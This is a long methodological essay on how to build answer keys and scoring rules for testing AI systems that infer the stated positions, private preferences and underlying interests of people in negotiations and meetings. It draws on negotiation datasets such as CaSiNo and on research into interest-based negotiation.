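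An AI can understand messages better than it understands the people who send them. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 simulated negotiations between AI agents in which the researchers knew the hidden answers. The agents were better at predicting the beliefs their partners stated than at working out the hidden facts those beliefs were about. An agent's estimate of its partner's preferences also changed when the researchers altered only the agent's own stake. A tester who scored the agents only against what their partners stated would have missed much of this.

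### Meetings of more than two people

Both players in a campsite negotiation have to say something because they take turns, but in a larger meeting some people stay silent. The readers should label those people's positions "not stated" rather than assume that they agree with whoever spoke last. Having many "not stated" entries can make a poor system look good. Suppose ten people attend a meeting about four issues, and only two of them speak, each giving a view on every issue. The answer key then has 40 entries, of which 32 are "not stated", so a system that always answered "not stated" would score 80%. The tester should score the entries where somebody took a position separately from the rest.

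People also speak for each other. If Ana says "Ben and I both want the door kept shut", the readers can record this as her position. For Ben they should write "not stated", with a note that Ana attributed the view to him, unless he confirms it. The same applies if Ben is absent and Chloe reports that he won't sign the lease without a noise limit, and the minutes can record that she reported it. A delegate with a mandate is different, because a union or a committee can have a position of its own. The simplest solution is to give the group its own row in the key and the delegate a separate row for anything they say on their own behalf.

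Positions are harder to follow when several people are talking, since twenty minutes may pass before someone returns to a subject. Ben might oppose evening opening at first and later say he could live with it until eight o'clock. Readers should keep both positions, note where each occurs, and include the eight o'clock condition. They also need a rule for demands that people stop mentioning. If Ben says nothing more about noise after the break, he may have given up or he may think he has made his point. It seems best to let a stated position stand until the person withdraws or replaces it.

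Polite assent is hard to score because people can agree to something without wanting it. If Chloe says "fine by me" when Ana asks for the Saturdays, the answer key should record that she accepted the arrangement, which is enough for the minutes, and not list it among her demands. She may have been telling a white lie to avoid a quarrel, but readers labelling positions don't have to decide whether she was. *TactfulToM* (2025) is one test of whether models understand such lies.

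How warmly someone accepts a deal is also weak evidence of how well it suits them. In the sample dialogue from Chawla and colleagues, one player accepts the final deal with "Hmm alright then". This sounds grudging, but the deal gives that player all three packages of water, their top priority.

Groups add pressure to conform. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand groups, treats conformity as one reason you can't predict what a group will do by adding up its members' intentions. A chair who asks "So we're all agreed?" and hears nothing may well record the decision as unanimous. A reader should label each silent person "not stated", unless the group has a rule that silence counts as consent.

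## Scoring against what participants privately prefer

Nobody can check a guess about Ben's private preference against the transcript, because he never told the others that he cared most about the rent. The tester needs evidence from outside the conversation, and can get it by assigning people preferences before they talk, asking them in confidence about their real ones, or having each person choose alone among concrete options afterwards.

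### Assigned payoffs

In a role-play, the tester can give each player an assigned payoff, which is a table of points for the possible outcomes, and pay them a little for each point they earn. Someone playing Ben might get 50 points for a lower rent and 10 for a noise limit. The tester then knows the right answer before anyone speaks, and it stays the same however well the player bluffs. This also saves the cost of labeling. CaSiNo's 1,030 campsite negotiations come with 2,060 answers, each a player's assigned ranking of food, water and firewood.

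Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained models to read a conversation from one player's side and predict this order for the other player. They also trained the models on the reasons players had written down for wanting each item, and on a separate set of negotiations over books, hats and balls in which people mostly just exchanged offers. After seeing five messages from the other player, the best model got the whole order right 63.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for random guessing and 28.5% for a simple model based on word counts.

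Those models are now obsolete. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* gives newer results on a harder measure, which averages the scores after one to five messages, weighting the early ones more heavily. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, scored 53.8%. The best model from 2022 had scored 48.7% on this measure, and a model with 70 billion parameters that received only instructions scored 37.3%. These figures aren't comparable with the 63.6%, which comes from late in the conversation. Both newer models were built on 2024 systems, so their scores don't show what the strongest current systems could do.

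### Marking a guessed order

Three items can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing gets the order right about one time in six. Exact match gives credit only when the whole order is right. Top-choice accuracy gives credit whenever the first item is right. Rank correlation gives partial credit for orders that are nearly right. A common version is Kendall's tau, which for three items is τ = (C − D) / 3, where C is the number of pairs the system ordered correctly and D is the number it ordered incorrectly.

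If a player's true order is food, water, firewood, the six possible guesses score as follows.

| Guess | Exact match | Top choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, water, firewood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food, firewood, water | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Water, food, firewood | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Water, firewood, food | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Firewood, food, water | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Firewood, water, food | 0 | 0 | −1 |

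Two of the guesses have a tau of 0.33, but they would not be equally useful to a mediator, who would offer this player the food based on one and the water based on the other. Anyone testing a system meant to help people find trades should therefore report top-choice accuracy as well as the correlation.

Chawla and colleagues' best model identified the right top item 82.8% of the time, compared with 32.5% for guessing. Every exact match also has the right top item, so the model must have found the top item but swapped the other two in about 19% of cases. These cases make up slightly more than half of its mistakes. The researchers reported a partial-credit measure called NDCG, which gives the most weight to the top of the list, rather than a rank correlation.

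Testers should check which measure a paper uses before comparing scores. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.4% accuracy on CaSiNo, but this may not be an improvement on 63.6%. It is the classification accuracy of the part of the system that estimates beliefs, which isn't necessarily the share of whole orders the system got right. On a measure that counts pairs of items, for instance, random guessing scores 50%. A system that ranked 74.4% of pairs correctly might have only 23% of whole orders right if all its mistakes were swaps of two neighbouring items, or as many as 74% if they were all complete reversals.

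A ranking also leaves out how much more a person wants one thing than another. Suppose a player ranks food first, water second and firewood third, and can have either three packages of food and one of water, or all the water and all the firewood. With CaSiNo's 5, 4 and 3 points per package, the first deal is worth 19 points and the second 21. If each package of food were worth 10 points, the first deal would be worth 34 and the player would choose it instead, although the ranking hasn't changed. To predict who will accept a proposal, a system has to estimate the points as well as the ranking.

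Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, scored estimates of how many points each option was worth to each party. Six AI agents negotiated over building a sports facility, each with private scores for every option and a minimum total it would accept. The researchers measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true scores. When a language model guessed the scores directly, the error was 163. Combining its reading of the conversation with a statistical model of the offers reduced the error only to 159. Yet all six parties agreed in 62% of runs when every agent used the combined method, compared with 32% when every agent guessed directly. Konishi and colleagues point out that the combined method's errors were spread more evenly across the parties. The average error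 can be low even when one party is badly misread, and that is enough to prevent a unanimous deal.

### Orders that the conversation never reveals

Even an ideal reader would score below 100% on CaSiNo, because some players never reveal their whole preference order. If a player only talks about needing food, the reader can put food first but has to guess whether water or firewood comes second.

To see how well a person could do, Chawla and colleagues had one of the paper's authors read 100 of the dialogues. She got 75% of the orders right, and the model got 66%. When she was unsure, she could list several orders, and the researchers picked one at random. In many of the dialogues that she or the model got wrong, the players had spent the early messages on small talk or had discussed little except their top priority. In others, players hinted at what they wanted in long replies or, out of sympathy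 for the other player, gave away things they needed. She handled these hints and sympathetic concessions better than the model did.

The ceiling on exact match is the probability of the most likely order given what people said, averaged over all the conversations. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 60 reveal a player's whole order of three items, 30 reveal only the top item and 10 reveal nothing. An ideal reader would get all of the 60 right and, by guessing, about half of the 30 and a sixth of the 10, or about 77 in total. A system that scored 64% would then be about 13 points below the best possible score, rather than 36.

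The expert's 75% is only a rough guide to the best possible score on CaSiNo, because a sample of 100 could easily be eight points off in either direction and a better reader might notice more. But scores seem to depend on how much the players reveal. When both players had similar priorities and had to compete for the same items, the best model got 68.8% of orders right, against 60.3% when their priorities differed. Chawla and colleagues had expected this, because competing players state their preferences and make offers more often. The students in NegotiationToM scored 91% on the same corpus, but their questions were about what players had said, so the gap between 91% and 75% doesn't precisely measure what the players kept to themselves.

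AI negotiators also leave some of their preferences unclear. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents playing buyers and sellers inferred each other's preferences better than chance from the conversation alone, but did much better when they had explicit information about those preferences.

If a conversation doesn't reveal the whole order, a good system should express doubt, but exact match gives no credit for that. The tester can ask for a probability for each of the six orders and use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the truth, where the true order counts as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the player has revealed only that food comes first. A system that gives a probability of one half to each of the two remaining orders scores 0.083. A system that picks one of them with complete confidence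 scores 0 if it is right and 0.333 if it is wrong, an average of 0.167. That is worse than the 0.139 it would get for giving all six orders the same probability.

On this measure, the trained 8-billion-parameter model in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* scored 0.114. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.194, which is worse than if it had said it had no idea. The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger model, because the researchers estimated its probabilities by asking it five times and counting the answers. Another model in the study, trained directly on the true orders, put the right order first 45% of the time but scored 0.163 because it was too confident when it was wrong. A mediator who relied on that model would often propose the wrong trade, with no warning that the guess was doubtful.

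### Do assigned points resemble real wants?

The players in CaSiNo want a small bonus, and perhaps to be pleasant to a stranger, rather than the firewood they bargain over. A player who gives up the food because they were moved by the other player's story about hungry children may prefer that outcome to a few more points. The tester would still mark a system wrong for noticing this, because the answer key records only the order on the player's card.

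The CaSiNo players were also given a ranking, such as water first, and then thought of reasons for it. Ana, by contrast, wants Saturdays because she needs to reach her customers. Reasons that people invent to fit a ranking may be tidier and easier to infer than the reasons they have in real life.

Random assignment stops a system from scoring well by relying on stereotypes, because a player's age or job has nothing to do with the order on the card. But real preferences do depend on people's circumstances, and random assignment can't test whether a system can make sensible use of Ana's line of work.

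Chawla and colleagues mention a further limitation, that the priorities stay fixed throughout the negotiation. Real people may change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Assigned payoffs are still the best way to test whether a system can detect a bluff, because the tester knows for certain that the player is bluffing. They provide weaker evidence that the system would understand people pursuing their own aims.

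### Reading priority from strength of wording

When people don't state their priorities, a system might try to infer them from how strongly they speak. Do, Yoon and Jung (2026), in *MIND*, tested this with AI agents planning a trip together. Each agent had private scores from 1 to 10 for how much each item, such as the price of restaurants, mattered to it. A language model had generated these scores, so they resembled assigned payoffs. The agents had to infer each other's scores from the discussion.

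The researchers' instructions made this much easier than it would be with people, because they gave the listening agents most of what they needed to convert wording into scores. The researchers told the agents to sound strict and urgent about items scored 9 or 10, firm at 7 or 8, warm from 4 to 6, and neutral below that. They also told the listening agents that words like "must" and "essential" indicated a 9 or 10, and that "prefer" indicated a 4 or lower.

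Do and colleagues report that the agents inferred hidden priorities with 90.2% accuracy, but this counts any guess within two points of the true score as correct. Accuracy was 67.7% when guesses had to be within one point. The average error over 359 guesses was 1.27 points, and the correlation between guessed and true scores was 0.69.

Two points is a wide margin on this scale. In one printed example, two agents judged a proposer to be firm, at about 7, when the true score was 5, which the instructions class as flexible. Both guesses count as correct, although a listener might give way to a proposer only if they thought the proposer was firm. A system that always answered 7 would be marked correct for every true score from 5 to 9. It might have done well here, because the researchers deliberately formed groups with several conflicts over items scored from 6 to 8, but they don't report how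 a constant guess would have scored. The correlation is better evidence that the agents inferred something about the preferences, because a constant guess can't vary with the true scores.

With real people, strong wording often reveals the position more clearly than the preference. Ben speaks forcefully about noise and says little about the rent, so a system that followed MIND's rules would conclude that he cared most about noise. Konishi and colleagues' method has a similar problem because it assumes that the agents are broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could give less weight to remarks that don't fit the speaker's offers. That would help with Ben only if his offers revealed his interest in the rent.

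### Confidential self-report

The tester can also ask real participants what they want. After the workshop meeting, each tenant could fill in a form that the others will never see, ranking the four issues and saying which proposals they would accept. Answers supplied by the people concerned are called first-party labels. The stakes are real and nobody has to play a role, so the method suits almost any meeting whose participants are willing to answer.

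*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) shows how far such answers can differ from what readers infer. It uses a series of surveys of Americans from 2020 and early 2021, in which some respondents volunteered their Twitter names. Five of its authors read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people and judged whether each writer was for, against or neutral towards Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks or COVID-19 vaccines. They compared their judgements with the writers' survey answers.

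Leaving aside people whose survey answers were neutral, more than 90% of those the readers judged from their tweets to support Trump or to oppose masks, vaccines or lockdowns had said the same in the survey. But about 30% of those who seemed to favour masks or vaccines had given survey answers against them, and about a quarter of those who seemed to oppose Trump had said in the survey that they supported him.

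Joseph and colleagues identify three causes of these mismatches. One is timing, since people often tweeted about a subject long after they were surveyed about it. Some people who rejected the idea of a vaccine in 2020 later got one and tweeted about it. But timing can't be the only cause, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, even when the gap in time was the same.

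The readers' judgments may also have differed from the survey answers because tweets and survey answers measure different things. Many parents who tweeted that they were exhausted by teaching their children at home still supported lockdowns as a health measure. People may also be unwilling to post some opinions they would give in a survey. Where the readers' judgments and the survey answers differed, the tweets tended to look more liberal, and Twitter's users leaned left.

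The remaining cause is error by the readers or the survey respondents. The readers agreed almost perfectly when both were very confident. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident, and their agreement on those tweets was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha.

The readers almost never identified the people whose survey answers were neutral. In the survey, 44% of respondents counted as neutral about vaccines, meaning they were neither vaccinated nor extremely likely or unlikely to be. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds, while a survey also reaches those who are still deciding. Meetings may have the same bias. If Chloe hardly minds whether the workshop opens in the evenings, she will probably say nothing or go along with whoever spoke last. The form should therefore let people answer "no strong preference", and the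 tester should report separately how often the system recognizes them.

### What the question asks for

A label that people give their own data can still describe something other than what the AI is meant to infer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit social media posts they had written in the past year and label the emotions in them. The participants submitted 729 posts and chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers also collected labels for each post from six human readers and five language models. Three of the readers shared the post writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

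Li and colleagues compared the readers' majority choices with the authors' own. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each emotion so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the readers' labels that the author also chose) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the readers also chose). Readers who resembled the author scored 0.32 and the other readers 0.28. The language models, which are now out of date, scored 0.40.

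The models did better because they found more of the authors' emotions. Their recall was 0.50, against 0.29 for the readers who resembled the author, which is an improvement for most purposes. Precision was 0.38 for both, so an emotion named by a model was no more likely to be one the author had chosen than an emotion named by one of these readers.

These low scores may not mean that readers can't tell what people feel, because the researchers asked each post's author to select the emotions they believed it expressed. Someone who felt miserable while writing a cheerful holiday message could truthfully label it "joy". The answer key therefore partly reflects what the text conveys, even though it came from the only people who knew how they had felt.

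A tester who wants to learn participants' private preferences has to avoid the same ambiguity. If the tester asks Ben, "What was your main concern in the meeting?", he could honestly answer "noise", because he raised that concern. It would be better to ask the clumsy but clearer question, "If you could settle one issue exactly as you liked, and nobody would know that you had chosen it, which would it be?"

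### When people misreport

Ben might put noise first on the form too. He may not trust the tester to keep his answer secret, or he may want to seem consistent. If he thinks the results could influence the settlement, he has a reason to exaggerate. Some people will also answer carelessly. Li and colleagues found labels that looked spurious but kept them in the analysis, because nobody else can verify what an author felt.

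The tester can reduce these problems by collecting the forms after the tenants have signed the agreement, when they have less to gain from a false answer, and by having someone unconnected to the workshop keep the forms. Asking about the same preference twice in different ways also helps. Ben could rank the four issues on one page and, a few pages later, choose between a lower rent and a strict noise limit. If the answers conflict, the tester can mark that item as unreliable and leave it out of the main score.

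Asking twice also shows how much accuracy the tester can reasonably expect. If people choose the same top issue only 85% of the time when asked again an hour later, a system that matches their first answer 80% of the time is close to the best result the tester could hope for. Asking twice won't detect a lie if the person repeats it.

### Separate choices after the talk

The tester can instead give everyone the same options after the meeting and have them choose without conferring. Ben might choose among paying a quarter of the rent with no noise limit, paying a third with a strict limit, and having no agreement. His choice shows what he would give up for lower rent, even if he might find that hard to describe. If the group allows it, the tester can promise to put one randomly chosen answer into effect, which gives Ben a good reason to answer honestly.

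In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used participants' separate choices to find disagreements they hadn't noticed. In the opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old software library that the client still uses, but the engineer prepares for its modern successor, PyTorch. Nothing in the transcript looks like a disagreement. To find such cases, a system reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer independently. If two people choose different options, they disagree, so no outside reader has to judge whether their views differ.

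Most of the results come from simulated people. The researchers had a language model write conversations between two characters with planted hidden disagreements, and had another model answer the questions as each character would. The best general model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 49.5%. It found 57.7% of the planted disagreements. Its precision was 44.7%, so more than half of the questions that counted towards the score failed to expose a genuine hidden disagreement. When simply asked to list the hidden disagreements, GPT-5.4 scored 32.2%. IoA-Prober-8B, a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task, scored 51.8%.

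When the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the characters' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82%. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model went from 28% to 76%, well above any model's best score from public information alone. This supports the idea that what a conversation reveals limits how well a model can score, although the private information came close to giving the answers away. But the small model had also been missing clues in the public information, since training raised its score to 51.8% with only the transcript and the participants' public roles to go on.

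Liu and colleagues also tried the method in 18 real meetings with 43 participants. Each person answered three sets of questions without knowing which system had written them, then marked which differences were genuine disagreements that nobody had voiced. IoA-Prober-8B found an average of 2.89 per meeting and GPT-5.4 found 1.89. Together with a third system, they found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. The true number is probably higher, since people could only confirm disagreements that the systems' questions covered.

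Not all of these disagreements are about private preferences, since the lead and the engineer may want the same project and differ only about what a word means. A tester who wants an answer key of private preferences should write the questions in advance, so that every system gets the same ones. The answer options should be outcomes, and the system predicts from the transcript which one each person chose. Shuffling the options also helps, because some people tend to pick whatever comes first.

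A tester who is building a key should also keep each person's answers private. If Ben knows that Ana and Chloe will see which option he picked, his choice becomes another public statement. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses their tool in a workplace get everyone's consent and show the results to all the participants, to prevent an employer from using it to spy on staff. Sharing the results is sensible for a tool meant to clear up misunderstandings, but a tester should adopt only the consent requirement.

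### Preferences that form during the talk

Both the form and the separate choices depend on people already having had a preference for the system to infer. Someone may have had no view about evening opening until the tester asked, and then formed one in seconds. The answer is sincere and may predict how that person will vote next week, but the transcript can't contain evidence of an opinion that didn't exist yet. A system that answered "undecided" would be marked wrong under the key, even though the person was undecided during the meeting.

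Preferences can also change during a conversation. Suppose Ana arrives wanting Saturdays, hears Chloe describe how quiet the building is after six, and leaves wanting the evenings. If the tester asks Ana only at the end, a system that correctly infers her preference from the first half hour will seem wrong. The tester can ask her before and after the meeting and score questions about each time separately.

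Asking people to write down a ranking beforehand may make them defend it more stubbornly. If there are enough meetings, the tester can check for this by asking beforehand in a random half of them and comparing the discussions. It also helps to ask people how sure they are, because missing a preference somebody has held for years is a worse mistake than missing one they formed as the meeting ended.

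Testers can check the methods against each other by using them together. After a role-play with assigned payoffs, they can ask the players in confidence what they were trying to get. If a player says she gave up the food because she felt sorry for her partner, the tester can score that dialogue separately instead of treating the payoffs on her card as the correct answer. In a real meeting, a person's form and choice may conflict. Ben might rank the rent first on his form, then choose the proposal with the strict noise limit because he has promised a neighbour to keep the place quiet. If the system's job is to predict votes, the tester should use the choice, since voting also means choosing between whole proposals.

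## Scoring against the interests behind the preferences

An answer key based on interests is the hardest of the three to build. A tester can copy a position from the transcript and learn a private preference by asking Ana to choose between two proposals, but her choice won't show why she made it. She might pick the Saturday slot because her customers work during the week, because she has a weekday job, or because she likes having the workshop to herself.

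An interest explains a preference, so every interest in the key implies something about how the preference would change if circumstances were different. If Ana wants Saturdays to see customers who work on weekdays, she should care much less about Saturdays once those customers can come at another time. Nobody at the meeting sees that happen, and Ana may never have thought about it.

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to make software agents negotiate over interests. A program can't work with a vague idea of "the reason behind a demand", so they had to define that reason precisely, and a tester can use their definitions.

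### Goals, plans and preferences

In interest-based negotiation, the parties tell each other the goals behind their demands and look for other ways to achieve them. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) gave the first formal account of how software agents could do this. Most earlier systems gave each agent fixed preferences. In this account, an agent prefers something because it helps achieve a goal, which may serve a further goal. The chain ends at an intrinsic goal, which the agent holds for its own sake.

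One of their examples is an academic who wants to go to Sydney to present a paper at a conference. Someone points out that a conference in Perth would do just as well and cost less. The academic may then stop wanting to go to Sydney but still want to present the paper just as much.

Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, added costs. In their model, a plan is a tree with a goal at the top, smaller goals below it, and the resources needed to achieve them at the bottom. The cost of plan P to agent i is

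costᵢ(P) = Σ valᵢ(x), summed over every resource x that the plan needs,

where valᵢ(x) is what the agent believes x is worth. The agent prefers the cheapest plan that achieves its goal, and this determines what it asks for and how much it will pay.

The top goal in Ana's tree might be to keep her business going, and the goal below it might be to see a dozen customers a month who work on weekdays. At first she knows two ways to see them. She could take the Saturday slot for an extra £60 a month in rent, or visit them at home for £80 in van hire and £20 in fuel. Then Chloe mentions that the building stays open until nine. Ana realizes that her customers could come after work, and that this would cost her £35 for heating and £10 for locking up.

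| Way of seeing the customers | Resources needed | Monthly cost | Ana's ranking before | Ana's ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday slot | Extra rent £60 | £60 | 1 | 2 |
| Home visits | Van £80, fuel £20 | £100 | 2 | 3 |
| Evening opening | Heating £35, locking up £10 | £45 | Not considered | 1 |

Ana's first choice has changed, so an answer key made of private preferences needs a new entry. Her interest is still to see customers outside working hours. If her customers all retired and could come on weekday mornings, she would no longer need to do that, and the entries for both her preference and her interest would have to change.

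The tree explains the ranking, but a tester can't infer the tree from the ranking because, as Rahwan and colleagues observe, different people may choose the same product for different reasons.

### What negotiators gain by asking why

Pasquier and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants to rent a car for four days. The dealer asks for $400, the customer offers $200, and they can't agree until the dealer asks what the car is for. The customer wants to drive to a conference in Sydney. The dealer also sells plane tickets and says that flying would be cheaper. The customer, who hadn't realized this, asks for a ticket at $250, and the dealer agrees. If the dealer makes the same profit on the ticket as on the car, neither has conceded anything.

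To find out how often this works, they simulated pairs of agents that negotiated each case twice, once only exchanging offers and once also able to ask why when bargaining failed. An agent that was asked named the goal one level up. The other agent could then suggest a cheaper way to achieve that goal, ask about the next goal up, or give up. The questions ended at the top of the tree.

Each agent misjudged the value of what the other owned by −70% to +70%, in steps of five percentage points. That gives 29 possible errors for each agent and 841 combinations. The researchers generated 100 random cases for each combination and ran both versions, making 168,200 negotiations for each of three scenarios.

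Asking for reasons helped when agents undervalued each other's goods. When a buyer and a seller both undervalued the other's goods, the buyer reached its goal in 13.4 more negotiations per hundred than with offers alone. (This figure may be too high. The researchers give 4.3 as the average gain over all cases with an undervaluing buyer, but the average should be at least 6.7 if 13.4 is right and asking never did harm, as they report for buyers and sellers.) When both agents had goals and both could ask, together they reached 8.1 more goals per hundred negotiations. Asking didn't help when both overvalued each other's goods, because their offers were so generous that they agreed at once and never needed to ask.

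In a version where only one agent could ask why, that agent sometimes did worse. If it overvalued the other's goods while the other undervalued its own, it reached its goal 1.8 fewer times per hundred. Pasquier and colleagues trace this to a rule in the program. An agent that received a suggestion reconsidered all its plans, while the agent that made the suggestion had dropped each plan after a failure and could run out.

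The simulations support the idea that knowing a person's goal can lead to deals that offers alone would miss. They don't show that anyone could infer the goal from a conversation, because the agents, unlike a tester, could rely on truthful answers and a complete, shared list of which resources would achieve which goals. Pasquier and colleagues accept that a negotiator could hide or invent a goal, and they could not prove that their agents would never have a reason to. Their model also assumes that the agents' goals don't interfere with each other. *A formal analysis of interest-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2009) began to relax that assumption in a simpler version of the model that could be analysed mathematically.

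Gal, D'souza and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation*, ran an experiment with 22 people. Each player had to move a piece across a board of coloured squares to a goal square that the other player couldn't see. Every move used up a chip of the matching colour, so players traded chips. Some players could ask each other to reveal their goals, and others played the same games without that option. Players who revealed a goal gained an average of 41 points from negotiating, against 23 for players in the same position who had no chance to reveal one. Players who asked gained about as much as counterparts who couldn't ask, 8 points against 9. With so few people, the difference for players who revealed their goals only just reached statistical significance.

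This experiment's design is also useful to testers. In a role-play with assigned payoffs, the experimenter decides how much a player wants each thing. Gal and colleagues instead assigned a goal and left the players to work out which chips they wanted. A player might want a purple chip because the shortest route required one, then stop wanting it when another route opened up. With this design, the tester knows the interest for certain, and the preference follows from it. In a role-play of the workshop meeting, the tester could tell the person playing Ana when Ana's customers are free and let that person decide what to ask for.

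### Asking why, and when to stop

In a real meeting, the tester has to get the interests by interviewing the participants, and each interview should start from what the person privately prefers. If the interviewer asks Ben why he wants a noise limit, he will give a reason for a demand he doesn't much care about, and the key will record an interest that doesn't explain his private preference. The confidential form from the previous key gives the right starting point, which for Ben is the rent.

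The interviewer then asks why, and asks the same about each answer. Ana's might run like this:

1. She wants the Saturday slot.
2. She wants her customers to be able to come, and they work on weekdays.
3. She needs to sell enough to keep the business going.
4. She wants to make her living from her own work.
5. She just does.

The simulated agents stopped at the top of a tree that the researchers had drawn for them. People have no such tree, so the interviewer stops when the answers begin to repeat or the person can't give a further reason. "What would that do for you?" is often a better question than "Why?", which can sound like a demand for an excuse.

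Any of Ana's middle answers could go in the key, so the tester needs a rule for choosing among them. A workable rule is to record the most specific answer that at least two different arrangements could satisfy. Only one arrangement gives Ana the Saturday slot, so that answer is too specific. Seeing customers who work on weekdays fits the rule, because evening opening or home visits would also let her do that. Making a living from her own work is too general, because it would fit many people and arrangements. The tester should fix the rule before the interviews and give it to the system. Otherwise a system that answers "to keep her business going" will lose marks for choosing a different level of generality, even though it has understood her.

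Finally, the interviewer writes the interest down in one sentence and asks Ana to confirm or correct it. People readily agree with a sensible account of themselves, so it is better to show her three sentences, including one the interviewer made up. If she accepts the made-up one as readily as the others, her confirmation is weak evidence that the others are right.

Some people will refuse to answer. Dsouza, Gal and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation*, found that most people reveal their objectives when asked. But revealing an objective in an experiment is much easier than admitting to being short of money. If Ben would rather not explain why the rent matters to him, the tester should leave his interest blank rather than fill it in from the transcript.

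### Offering a substitute

An interview gives only Ana's own account of her reasons. The interviewer can check it with a substitution test, offering her something that serves the supposed interest without giving her what she asked for. For example, they might ask, "Suppose you couldn't have Saturdays, but the workshop opened on two evenings a week and your customers could come then. Would you take that instead?"

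The used-car dealer in an example from Rahwan and colleagues does much the same. A buyer wants a station wagon because he has a big family. The dealer replies that modern sedans have enough room for a big family, and the buyer agrees to look at sedans. He probably wouldn't have agreed if he wanted a wagon for its looks.

When offering the substitute, the interviewer should keep everything else the same, including the rent, and explain how the substitute would meet Ana's need, since she can't accept it for that reason if she doesn't see the connection. It also helps to offer a second substitute that doesn't serve the interest, such as exclusive use of the workshop on Tuesday mornings. If Ana would accept that too, she may not have cared much about Saturdays, or she may be trying to please the interviewer.

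If Ana accepts the evenings and rejects the Tuesday mornings, her customers are probably at least part of the reason. They may not be the whole reason, because evenings would also suit someone with a weekday job. To separate the two explanations, the tester needs a substitute that serves only one of them. For example, a friend could offer to show Ana's work to her customers in a shop near their offices. That would help if she wants Saturdays for her customers, but not if she wants the time at her bench.

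A refusal is harder to interpret. It shows that Ana wouldn't swap what she has for this offer as she understood it. On the figures in the table, she would refuse home visits because they cost £100 and the Saturday slot costs £60, even though home visits would serve her interest perfectly well. She might also doubt that her customers would turn up in the evenings, or need her evenings for something else. If she has argued for Saturdays in front of the others, she may not want them to see her back down.

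The interviewer should therefore ask what is wrong with the offer and change only that. If Ana says that her customers wouldn't come after dark, she has confirmed the interest and disagreed only about the means. If she says that she cooks for her father in the evenings, the key should include a second interest. If she agrees that the customers would come, that the cost would be the same and that her evenings are free, but still refuses, the recorded interest is probably wrong or incomplete. She may simply want Saturdays, as some people want a green car, and the key should record that preference without inventing a need behind it.

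The test also makes scoring easier, because the tester can ask the system which of six substitutes Ana would accept and compare its answers with hers, instead of asking it to describe her interest. This is strictly a question about her preferences, but the system couldn't answer it from her ranking of the four issues on the agenda alone. It would also have to infer something about why she ranked them that way.

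### Several interests behind one preference

Ana may want Saturdays both because of her customers and because she travels with a friend who works nearby. In the formal account, one goal can serve several others, and an answer key should allow for this. After each reason Ana gives, the interviewer can ask, "If that were taken care of some other way, would you still want Saturdays?" and continue until she says no.

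The tester can then score a system on the share of Ana's interests it found and the share of its suggestions that were right. Both figures matter because a system that listed ten possible reasons for every demand would find nearly all the real ones, but a mediator wouldn't know which to act on.

Ana should also say which of her interests matters most, because a system that names only the customers and one that names only the journey with her friend would both score one out of two. If the journey is a small bonus to her, the first system gives a mediator almost everything they need, while the second would lead the mediator to waste everyone's time arranging lifts.

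### Answers that fit everyone

A system can score well on interests by being vague. The inference that someone wants to feel respected and to have some financial security is true of Ana, Ben, Chloe and nearly everyone else who rents a workshop.

To detect this, the tester can compare each answer with the wrong person's entry as well as the right one. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a system's answers when comparing them with the right person's entry, and 50% when using the entry for someone else at the same meeting. Most of the system's score then comes from statements that would fit either person. The 20-point gap better measures what the system has learned about individuals.

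Some interests are shared, so the gap will never be as large as the score. If Ben and Chloe both need to keep their costs down, the same answer should count as correct for both. The tester can leave such pairs out of the comparison.

### Judges who match one wording with another

Unless the system chooses from a list, somebody has to decide whether its answer means the same as the one in the answer key. "Needs to meet clients outside office hours" plainly matches "seeing customers who work on weekdays". "Wants more customers" is doubtful, but a lenient judge might accept it.

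The tester can tell the judge to count two descriptions as a match if the same arrangements would satisfy both. Handing out leaflets on a Tuesday might bring Ana more customers, but it wouldn't help her see people who are at work, so "wants more customers" fails even though it shares a word with the right answer. This rule is stricter than asking whether the two descriptions are similar, and judges who disagree can argue about particular arrangements.

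Testers often use a language model as the judge because there may be thousands of answers. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoCRATES*, a test of AI mediators, that irrelevant material distracts such judges. Their judge rates how close two parties are to agreement on each topic, but only at the points in the conversation where somebody discusses that topic. Its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of trained annotators, more than twice the correlation for an older method that scored every topic at every turn. Matching interests is a different task, but the same precaution makes sense. The judge should see only the system's answer, the entry in the key and the rule, not the transcript. A judge that has read the whole meeting may infer for itself what Ana wants and mark the system against that.

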